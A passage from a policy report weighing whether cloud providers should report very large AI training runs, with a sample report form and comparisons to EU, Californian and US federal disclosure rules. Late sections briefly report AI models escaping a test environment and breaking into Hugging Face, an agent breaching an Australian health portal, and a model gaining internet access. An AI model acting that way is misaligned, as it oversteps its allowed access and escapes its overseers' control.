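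Recent ownership figures give a better idea of how much AI compute the United States could cover by placing the reporting duty on American companies. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips.

But five percent is enough for frontier training. Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by then, so Chinese companies owned the equivalent of at least 650,000. That is more than six times the size of the cluster BIS wanted companies to report in 2024, although the chips belong to many companies and may be less suitable for a single run. Most of them are probably in China, where no American agency could demand a report. Satellite images might show the data centre but would not identify the model. Provider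 reports would reveal a run by Alibaba or DeepSeek to the United States only if the company rented chips abroad from a provider covered by the rule.

It is less clear whether reports would cover American companies' data centres in other countries. BIS agreed in 2024 to exclude the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies from its rule on foreign customers. A new law could include them, but the host country might object to an American company reporting on local customers. Congress had to pass the CLOUD Act in 2018 to make clear that American investigators could demand data that American providers stored abroad.

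### Foreign privacy law

Reports on customers in Europe could also conflict with European privacy law. Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans well enough. Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes if American providers have to collect information on European customers for the US government.

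The conflict may be narrower than this history suggests, because European data protection law mainly protects individuals and places fewer limits on data about companies. A report that a company used 50,000 chips for three months contains hardly any personal data beyond the names of owners and contacts. The broad identity checks that BIS proposed in 2024 would have caused much more difficulty, because they covered ordinary cloud customers.

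Foreign customers may object even where the law allows a report. Heim and colleagues note that the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022 under a surveillance law, and that China requires companies to help its intelligence services. They suggest that when a customer is based in an allied country, providers could instead report to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the United States. This would ease the objection but could delay the reports, and it works only if the ally has a similar rule.

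### Would reporting drive customers away?

If only one country requires reports, developers and providers could move their business elsewhere. Heim and colleagues take this risk seriously but do not measure it, and they call for research on how readily companies would move.

The contracts of 2026 suggest that the largest customers could not leave quickly. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon run until 2033 or later. Either side will be able to cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but Anthropic would still have to find a very large number of chips elsewhere. If the rule covered American companies' data centres everywhere, a developer trying to avoid a report would have to find a foreign provider, not just move the run to another country.

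None of this proves that developers would stay. They signed these contracts when no such rule existed, and a company planning its next data centre is freer to leave than one with chips already running.

Foreign developers that need less compute could switch to foreign providers most easily, because more providers can serve them and they may have no other ties to the United States. The rule BIS proposed in January 2024 covered only foreign customers' training runs, so a rule like it would give these developers a reason to switch. Covering American developers too would remove the advantage of being an American customer, but not the advantage of using a foreign provider.

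The more lasting answer is for several countries to adopt the same reporting duty. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. They also consider allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that require reports. This could persuade countries to adopt the duty when they would otherwise attract developers by requiring less disclosure. But it could also hurt American chip companies, and it would work only while the United States and its allies make the best chips.

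## What should a report contain?

A provider report should tell officials who is running a very large training job, where, when and on how many chips. This fits on about one page, and the provider can fill in most of it from its contract and billing records. The provider has to rely on the customer for almost anything else, and every extra detail is another business secret that could leak.

### The fields

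The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, the January 2024 proposal on foreign customers, comes closest to an official form. It called for the date and time of each login to the customer's account, but not the number of chips, their location or the network between them. The fields it listed suit an investigator tracing a hacker, but a government that wants early notice of frontier training needs different ones.

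| Field | Question it answers | How sure can the provider be? | Cost in confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and beneficial owners | Who is training, and who controls them? | Sure who pays, less sure who has ultimate control | Low for a well-known developer, higher for an unannounced one |
| Site | Which data centre would officials ask about or visit? | Certain | Moderate, because thieves could learn where the weights are |
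| Chip type and number | How large could the run be? | Certain | High, because competitors could work out the customer's spending |
| Network | Can all the chips work on one job? | Certain | Low |
| Start and expected end | When might a finished model exist? | Fairly sure of the start, but the end is the customer's guess | High, because it hints at a release date |
| Estimated operations, with a range | Is the run above the threshold, and by how much? | Sure of the maximum, unsure of the actual figure | High, because it hints at the size of the model |
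| Purpose, as the customer states it | Is this training or something else? | Sure only of what the customer said | Low if the customer picks from a short list |
| Contact for urgent questions | Whom can officials call tonight? | Certain | Very low |

The entry on ownership could easily grow too long. The possible requirements that Egan and Heim adapted from banking include lists of directors and board members, as well as the birth dates, home addresses and government identity numbers of owners and key staff. A provider may need these details to check an unfamiliar customer, but they would add nothing to a report on OpenAI. The provider could keep them on file in case officials ask for them.

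The form has to specify how to count operations. BIS's September 2024 draft in the Federal Register counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It also excluded "sparsity", a way of skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed. Without such conventions, two providers with identical clusters could report figures that differ by a factor of four.

Heim and colleagues recommend estimating operations per second as well as total operations. If a customer trained a model at two providers in turn to keep both totals below the threshold, each cluster's speed would still show that the cluster could train at that scale.

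The customer's statement of purpose is the least reliable field, because the provider may be unable to confirm it. The form could offer a few choices (pre-training, post-training, serving users, other) and label the answer as the customer's own. The provider would mark in a separate box whether its technical data agree with the answer, conflict with it or are inconclusive.

For an urgent question, officials need a contact who can find out within an hour what a cluster is doing. The January 2024 proposal asked each provider to name a contact, but this was the person in charge of its customer-identification programme, who would probably be a compliance officer.

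### Three ways to report

A government could settle for a short notice, follow the notice with questions, or collect data on the cluster continuously.

| Design | What officials receive | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Who, where, how much and when | Quick and cheap, with little to leak | No explanation if something looks odd |
| Short notice, then questions | The same, plus answers on points that officials choose | Detail only where officials want it | Answers may come too late |
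| Continuous usage data | A stream of readings from the cluster | Changes show up almost at once | Very large volume, and very revealing |

Under BIS's September 2024 draft, companies would have sent a notice and then answered questions from BIS. The law firm Steptoe understood the draft to allow a fairly general first notice with no standard format, because the details would come later. Companies could have filed quickly, and BIS could have changed its questions as the technology changed. But free-form emails are hard to compare, and a vague one would have given BIS little idea of what to ask. A fixed one-page form would avoid these problems and still allow BIS to ask questions afterward.

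The answers also have to arrive in time. BIS's limit is 30 days, but the largest known AI site could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 19 days. The January proposal gave providers 15 days to answer follow-up questions.

Banking offers a precedent for sending questions to named contacts. Police and other investigators can ask banks whether they hold accounts for a suspect, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) passes the questions on. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects. The programme had 20,095 contacts at 13,887 institutions, and the requests led to 64,259 positive responses. A scheme for frontier training would need contacts at only a few companies, but its questions would be harder to answer, because a bank mainly has to search its records for a name.

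With continuous data, the agency could see when a customer had extended or abandoned a run, and no one would have to file an update. But if 40,000 chips each sent nine readings a second, the number that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used, the agency would receive about 31 billion readings a day. The data would also show how efficiently the developer trains and how often its runs fail. Heim and colleagues think that spot checks may be enough for less risky activities and that regulators could require continuous monitoring for riskier ones. In their scheme the provider does the monitoring, so the government would not need the raw data.

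### The four topics in BIS's questions

BIS's questions had to cover four topics. A provider could have answered only some of them.

| Topic | What a provider could answer | What only the developer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training activities and their security | Chips, dates, physical security, protection of the network | Training data and methods, plans at other sites, which employees can alter the run |
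| Ownership and protection of model weights | How it protects the storage it rents out | Who owns the weights, where other copies are, who can download them |
| Results of safety tests | Nothing | Everything |
| Other risks to safety or national security | Attempted break-ins, use that conflicts with the customer's stated purpose | Dangerous abilities, unreliable behaviour, known misuse |

BIS was interested in test results showing, among other things, whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help people without a state's resources obtain biological weapons. Under the draft, developers reported their own runs, so it made sense to ask them for these results. But the text in AGORA required everyone who filed a notice to cover the same four topics, even a cloud company that had only reported a cluster. If providers report the runs, the agency should send most of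 these questions to the developer named in the report.

Questions about security have to go to both the compute provider and the developer, because the two usually divide the work. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software, runs firewalls and keeps customers' systems separate, while the customer protects its own programs and data and decides which employees have access. A provider could therefore truthfully report that its data centre is well guarded while one of the developer's employees was copying the model's weights through an ordinary account. Heim and colleagues also think that even good security at both companies would almost certainly not stop state-backed hackers.

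### A completed report

The companies in this example are invented. Larkspur AI has rented 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips from Northfield Cloud for a training run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filed by, and date | Northfield Cloud, 8 January 2027 |
| Run reference | LARK-07 (Larkspur gives the same reference to every provider it uses for this model) |
| Customer | Larkspur AI, Inc., Delaware |
| Beneficial owners | Two founders, with 31% and 27%; nobody else has 25% or more, or substantial control |
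| Site | Northfield Campus 2, Ohio |
| Chips | 40,000 Nvidia GB300, with a combined peak of 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second |
| Network | One cluster, 800 gigabits per second per chip |
| Contract signed | 4 January 2027 |
| Expected training period | 1 March to 8 June 2027 (100 days) |
| Maximum possible operations | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Estimated operations | 2.7 × 10²⁶ (range 1.2 to 3.9 × 10²⁶) |
| Basis of the estimate | Assumed utilisation of 35% (range 15% to 50%) |
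| Purpose, as stated by the customer | Pre-training one general-purpose language model on all the chips |
| Provider's check of the purpose | Not possible before training starts |
| Urgent contact | Duty manager, day and night, with a direct telephone number |

The maximum assumes that every chip runs at peak speed for all 100 days. The estimate's range is wide because Northfield has not yet seen the job run and so allows for utilisation as low as Beam's. Even the low estimate is above 10²⁶ operations, so the run is reportable if Larkspur carries out its plan.

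### When the plan changes

Once training has started, Northfield sends a short update to confirm the date. Suppose it also measures utilisation and gets 30%, with a possible error of a tenth in either direction. The table shows the updates Northfield would file if Larkspur then extended, split or abandoned the run.

| | Extended | Split | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the change | 1 June | 15 April | 20 March |
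| What happens | Training will end on 8 July, 30 days later than planned | From 16 April, half of the job moves to 20,000 identical chips at another provider | Larkspur stops training and uses the chips to serve users |
| Operations at Northfield | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Range | 2.7 to 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 to 5.1 × 10²⁵ |

The extended run lasts 30% longer, but Northfield's estimate rises by only 11% because the chips were less busy than it had assumed. An update should therefore explain why a figure has changed. Otherwise officials could mistake a better measurement for a change of plan.

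If Larkspur splits the run, the other provider supplies about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming its chips are equally busy. That provider would not have to report under a rule based only on a total of 10²⁶ operations, but it would if the rule also covered contracts for clusters of at least 10¹⁹ operations per second, because the 20,000 chips have a peak speed of 4.5 × 10¹⁹. Both reports would carry the reference LARK-07, so officials would know to add them together.

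The abandoned run ends below the threshold, but Larkspur may have saved the partly trained model and could continue training it later or elsewhere. The agency should mark the run as stopped and keep the report. If Larkspur resumes training from the saved weights, the new report should use the old reference and include the operations already performed.

A run can also become reportable after it has started. The Department of Commerce gave the example of a US company that agrees to train a model for a foreign customer. The model is too small to report at first, but changes during training give the company reason to believe the model will meet the technical conditions.

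### Uncertain and overlapping reports

Sometimes the threshold falls inside the estimated range. If Larkspur rented the same cluster for only 30 days, Northfield's first estimate would be 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range of 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶. The rule has to specify which of these figures to compare with the threshold. Using the top of the range would cover some runs that turn out to be below the threshold, but it would avoid arguments about utilisation. Using the theoretical maximum would cover too many runs, since anyone who rented this cluster for 13 days would count as exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

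Correcting a mistake is different from reporting a change of plan. The January 2024 proposal gave providers 15 days to correct a report after learning that it had been inaccurate when they filed it. They also had to certify that each report was "true, correct, and complete", which is awkward for a report that includes an estimate and a completion date months away. It would be better for providers to certify that the facts from their records are accurate and that they made the estimates in good faith. The agency should keep the old versions of corrected reports, because repeated corrections in the same direction might reveal a careless or dishonest filer.

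When a customer runs many small jobs on one large cluster, the provider should file a single report that gives the customer's capacity and states that no job is large enough to be reportable. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could show they had trained several smaller models, and that the provider could check this against the customers' actual use. Suppose Larkspur divided its 40,000 chips into ten separate groups for the 100 days. Each group could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so no job confined to one group could reach 10²⁶. Northfield would only need to confirm that the groups were not working together and that the jobs did not belong to the same model.

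Duplicate reports are likely when several companies supply the same machines. The January proposal dealt with one such case. If a company trained a model on its own equipment in somebody else's building, the company had to report and the building's owner did not. To avoid counting a run twice, officials need to know which chips each report covers. When two reports have the same run reference, officials should add them if they cover different chips and merge them if they cover the same ones.

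### What happens when banks report too much

American banks file two main kinds of report. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. They must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports.

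According to Egan and Heim, regulators failed to enforce banks' duty to report from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

Most of the currency reports now go unread. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, financial institutions filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law-enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% in FinCEN's search system during that period. The audit did not cover use by intelligence agencies, so the total share opened may be higher.

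One cause is that the threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. Another is that filing is often safer than not filing. Banks may exempt some low-risk customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that exemptions took more time, cost more and carried a greater risk of breaking the rules than filing the reports.

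The form has also grown, to 57 fields. Some are officially optional, but examiners expect banks to fill them in if they know the answer. Banks gave the customer's gender in 77% of reports, for example, although about 60% of law-enforcement agencies rarely or never used it. About 94% of agencies used account numbers at least occasionally. Investigators also complained about reports that combined many unrelated transactions, which made it harder to follow the money. One bank described reports with more than 750 parties. A compute provider could make the same mistake by reporting the total of all a customer's jobs as one run.

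Unread reports may still be useful, since nobody knows in advance which ones an investigator will need. Nearly all the agencies in GAO's survey used currency reports and considered them important. FinCEN says that two-thirds of the investigations IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject who appeared in a currency report. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with a bank filing of any kind. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency report, according to the IRS (2026). Currency reports therefore started only about one investigation in a hundred, and mostly helped investigators learn more about people they already suspected.

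Size triggers both currency reports and reports on very large training runs, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, but there are far fewer training runs to report. If a few dozen runs a year exceed the threshold, officials can read every report, and even a few hundred would be manageable. A much lower threshold would be a problem. Egan and Heim warn that trying to monitor the compute of all AI models would produce "too much information to be useful". A more immediate concern is that the form will grow, because an agency can easily add fields even when it receives very few reports.

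### Asking for less or for more

Providers can complete a short form quickly and mostly from their own records. If a form asks for information that providers cannot check, they are likely to guess or copy the customer's answer, and officials may trust the response too much because it appears on an official form. Including details about data, methods or security would also make the reports a much more attractive target for spies. Officials who need such details about a particular run can request them for that run alone.

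The case for asking for more detail at the start is strongest when time is short. If a run lasts three weeks, officials may not have time for several rounds of questions. Some details are also useful only if the agency collects them from everyone. Measured utilisation, for example, would show whether the agency's estimates were generally too high. American law-enforcement agencies have made a similar argument about bank reports, telling GAO they were concerned that higher reporting thresholds would lose them intelligence and harm their investigations. FinCEN calculated that doubling the thresholds would have reduced currency reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

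The one-page form can meet most of these needs if the provider also has to keep detailed usage records and answer simple factual questions within a day or two. The provider already knows how many chips a customer has, so it does not need 30 days to say whether the number has changed. Longer deadlines make sense for questions about test results or security, which the developer has to answer.

When a developer trains on its own chips, there is more reason to ask for extra information from the start, because no separate company keeps the usage records. Weekly totals of chip use sent to the agency during the run would be harder to rewrite afterwards than records that stay with the developer.

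## How do provider reports compare with what AI developers disclose?

AI developers know much more about their models than compute providers do, but as of late 2026 few laws require developers to tell a government about a model before they finish training it. The main exception is the EU's AI Act. State laws in the US mostly concern releases, internal use and accidents, and a federal scheme announced in June 2026 is voluntary. Provider reports would contain much less about the model, but they would come from a company with its own records and would not depend on the developer's plans for release.

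### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act gives developers two weeks to report a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The two weeks start when the model meets that threshold or, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition makes early notice possible because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance, according to *Recital 112*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, therefore stresses that a notice can be due before training is complete.

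PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the developer has to state the estimated compute and how it made the estimate. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and does not present "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. If the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can classify it as presenting systemic risk.

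A developer that decides on such a run 30 days ahead would have to notify the Commission at least 16 days before training starts. The notice could come much later if the developer claimed not to know the run's size until it passed 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, the largest AI site known in May 2026 could reach that level in about nine hours, so the deadline would fall on the fifteenth day of training, less than five days before the end of a run the size of Grok 4's. But that claim would be hard to believe from a company that had reserved hundreds of thousands of chips for the run.

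The duty to notify is less clear when a developer keeps a model to itself. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that it owes no notice for a model that only its own staff will use.

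The European Commission seems to read the duty more broadly. Its *General FAQ* says that companies must notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", and its guidelines treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life. This supports early notice for a model on its way to market, but it does not settle whether developers must give notice of a model they never intend to release.

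The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission could not enforce it for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The percentage is larger for any company with turnover above €500 million.

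Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests show that the Commission is using its powers, but not whether developers send their notices on time. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the dates it learned of them. No public count of the notices appears to exist.

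### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before deploying such a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes its risk assessments, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

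The provision of *SB 53* closest to early notice covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. They are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

A summary may therefore arrive after the public has heard of the model. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If summaries are due every three months, there is a slightly better than even chance that none would be due in those six weeks.

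The law also lets developers decide much of what they disclose. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill set no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer could comply without stating how many chips it used, where they were or when training began.

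New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in 2027. Illinois has also passed a law modelled partly on California's. Huxiu notes that this law lists development among the activities it covers, but that its main disclosure duties still arise at deployment. Officials can learn about earlier stages only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

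### The federal scheme of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. They can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

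Officials get more time if it is counted back from a model's release to partners rather than from its public release. But they get no warning of training, because the government needs a model to test, and the developer's staff may already have been using that model for weeks. A developer could approach officials earlier to ask about a model under development, but it decides whether and when to do so.

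*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. To allow this, the government could publish a threshold for compute or ability while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy would use compute only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous abilities.

Developers don't have to take part in the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Just Security explains that the president could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without an existing law or a new one from Congress. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that developers who stay out may find it harder to win government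 contracts.

The administration finished the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. De Mooy adds that the release of GPT-5.6, the first OpenAI model to come out under the order, showed that nobody had defined when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end. In late September, six AI companies signed another voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which gives the government notice of a training run.

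The table compares when officials would receive each kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | When it is due | Before training ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | European Commission | Two weeks after the model passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer knows it will | Usually, if the developer plans to release the model in the EU |
| California transparency report | The public | Before deployment | No |
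| California summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | Only if staff already use an early version |
| California incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Only if something goes wrong during training |
| New York incident report (from 2027) | State government | Within 72 hours | Only if something goes wrong during training |
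| Federal early access | Agencies including the National Security Agency | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Normally not, though the developer can consult officials earlier |

### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI said it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before GPT-5.6 launched on 26 June, in a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No compute provider could have told officials what the models could do. OpenAI did not say how far in advance it gave this preview, so the lead time is unknown.

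The launch also showed why a developer might prefer to share less. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models only to a small group of partners. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. OpenAI cooperated but did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). If companies expect early disclosure to delay their products, they have a reason to understate a model's capabilities or approach officials later, whereas a provider's report on chips and dates leaves less room for understatement.

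Disclosure has been slower when something went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, more than a month after the incident. Huxiu adds that, according to security experts, OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue.

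The Australian government waited longer to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported that November. California's 15-day deadline might not have helped even if it had applied in Australia, because the law defines critical incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and the prime minister described the direct effects of this breach as minor.

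Campaigners have used such cases to call for mandatory disclosure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for greater visibility into internal use. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

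Provider reports would not have filled these gaps. Oracle or Microsoft might have reported that OpenAI was running a very large job, but neither could have learned from its billing records that a model had broken into Hugging Face. The cases are strong evidence for incident reporting by developers, but they support provider reports only weakly, by showing that officials can't count on hearing promptly about unreleased models.

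By contrast, a provider might have been able to check the pauses of autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so officials could have asked its providers for power and network readings, which would probably have shown a large training job stopping.

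Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run to January would have been harder to confirm. The public heard about the original date, in November, only once Anthropic had dropped it. If providers had to report the start of every large run, the absence of a report in December would support Anthropic's account, but the evidence would be fairly weak because Anthropic uses at least five providers and runs plenty of other work on the same chips.

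Developers also say little about compute when they publish information on their models, though Reflection AI's detailed report on Beam is an exception. Nobody appears to have counted how many model documents stated training compute in late 2026. For two in five of the models on its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI could not tell whether they had passed the EU's compute threshold.

### What only the developer can report

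An honest notice from an AI developer could be earlier and more accurate than a compute provider's report. The developer is the first to know about a planned training run. If it already has the chips it needs, it may not need to sign a new contract, so its provider might not notice anything until training starts. The developer also knows which jobs at different sites belong to the same model, how much post-training it plans, and whether a large job is a final run or an experiment.

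Developer disclosure could also be more useful than provider reports. Of two training runs with the same chips and dates, one may produce a chemistry model and the other a general-purpose assistant that is unusually good at hacking, and only the developer can tell officials which to expect.

AI's growing role in research makes the developer's knowledge more important. If AI agents do much of the research, a company might improve its models quickly without a matching increase in the compute used for its largest training run. A provider may see that a customer is running many copies of a model, but it can't normally tell whether the copies are writing training code or answering users' questions. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October 2026 that companies disclose how they use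 AI to develop new models.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks when nobody yet knows what the right rules are. They argue that companies have most of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to manage risks and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They also want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

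A government could conclude from this that it should improve developer disclosure rather than require reports from compute providers. A notice like the EU's, extended to models for internal use, would cover Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which train mostly on their own chips. It would put the duty to report on the company that has the information, and officials would not have to question several cloud companies that each know only part of a run.

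### What a provider's records add

This approach is weak because officials have few ways to check what a developer tells them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its description matches the law's design, in which the developer carries out the assessments and writes the summaries.

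Provider records can help verify the size and dates of a training run, but they can't verify a safety test. In the invented sample report, the chips that Larkspur AI rents from Northfield Cloud could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

Suppose Larkspur tells the government that its run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below a threshold of 10²⁶. If the run had used all the chips for the whole period, their utilisation would have been less than 12%, far below the 30% that Northfield measured. Larkspur may have an innocent explanation, such as having spent most of the time on failed attempts and small experiments. But officials would know to ask about the gap, and they could compare the answer with Northfield's technical data.

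Suppose Larkspur reports 9 × 10²⁶ operations instead. Northfield's chips could not have performed that many, so Larkspur must have made a mistake or also used other chips. The comparison could reveal a second provider, or a cluster that Larkspur owns, even though Larkspur did not intend to hide the run's size.

A provider report can also reveal a developer that has told the government nothing. A voluntary scheme covers only the companies that come forward, and even a compulsory one works badly if a new company doesn't know the rules or thinks they don't apply to it. The European Commission can place an unreported model in the EU's systemic-risk category, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

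This advantage is limited, however, because very few companies can afford a frontier run and officials already know the leading ones. A provider report would rarely name a company they hadn't heard of. A report on OpenAI or Anthropic would mostly add the dates, sites and amount of compute.

Provider reports are also less affected by arguments over definitions. The AI Act's coverage of a model may depend on whether the developer plans to sell it, and the federal scheme depends on secret tests of the model's hacking abilities. A cluster of 40,000 chips is the same size whatever the customer plans to do with the model. Huxiu expects that regulators may eventually create a category of "quasi-providers" to cover developers that are still training and testing. A reporting duty on compute providers would be another way to cover that stage.

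### The two sources side by side

| | Developer disclosure | Provider report |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Could come first, since the developer plans the run. In practice only the EU's notice is normally due before training ends | From the signing of the contract or the start of training, depending on the rule |
| Detail | Purpose, data, abilities, safety tests and every site used | Customer, site, chips, dates and an upper limit on compute |
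| Coverage | Rented and in-house runs, but only by developers that the law covers or that volunteer | About half of the compute of the five leading American developers, plus unknown customers |
| Incentive to be accurate | Penalties in the EU and California, but the developer gains from a favourable account and outsiders can check little of it | Separate billing records and usually little to gain from a false report, though some providers own shares in the customer |
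| Cost | High if it includes tests and security. BIS's 2024 estimate comes to about 333 hours a year for each company | Low. BIS expected 20 minutes per report, which is probably too little |

Early access under the June order could delay a model's release. Levi and colleagues advise developers to allow for up to 30 days of government review in their release plans. A month's delay could cost a leading company far more than filling out any form. Neither a provider report nor an EU-style notice has to cause such a delay, because the developer can continue training after the information is sent.

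### When it is worth having both

A provider's report adds most to a developer's notice when the provider and developer are separate companies and both record the facts being reported, mainly the number of chips, the site, the dates and the approximate compute. The developer's notice would explain what the training run is for, and the provider's report would make it risky for the developer to misstate the run's size. The two companies should file separately, because a provider that only countersigns the developer's form would be tempted to accept the developer's figures.

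The provider's report adds very little about the model's abilities, training data or safety tests, because Northfield could only copy Larkspur's answers. When a company such as Google trains on its own chips, the two reports would also mostly duplicate each other because both would draw on the same records, so one combined report would contain the same information.

Even when a well-known developer files promptly, routine reports from its compute provider may reveal a training run that the developer left out. Suppose Larkspur, a developer, filed notices for three runs and omitted a fourth. A routine report from its provider, Northfield, might be the only sign of the missing run. If Northfield kept its records and handed them over only on request, both companies would have less paperwork and officials could still check the figures Larkspur filed, but the government would lose that sign of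 the fourth run.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the provider's first report compulsory for every large run but make it very short. If the report matches the developer's notice, officials need nothing more from the provider unless the plan changes. If the developer has sent no notice, or one with very different figures, officials can ask both companies to explain.

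## What do satellite images, power permits and other public records show?

Public records can show that a company is building a very large AI data centre a year or more before it opens. They also cover sites that provider reports would miss, such as Google's own data centres and those in China. But they rarely show who is using the chips, and they almost never show when a training run begins.

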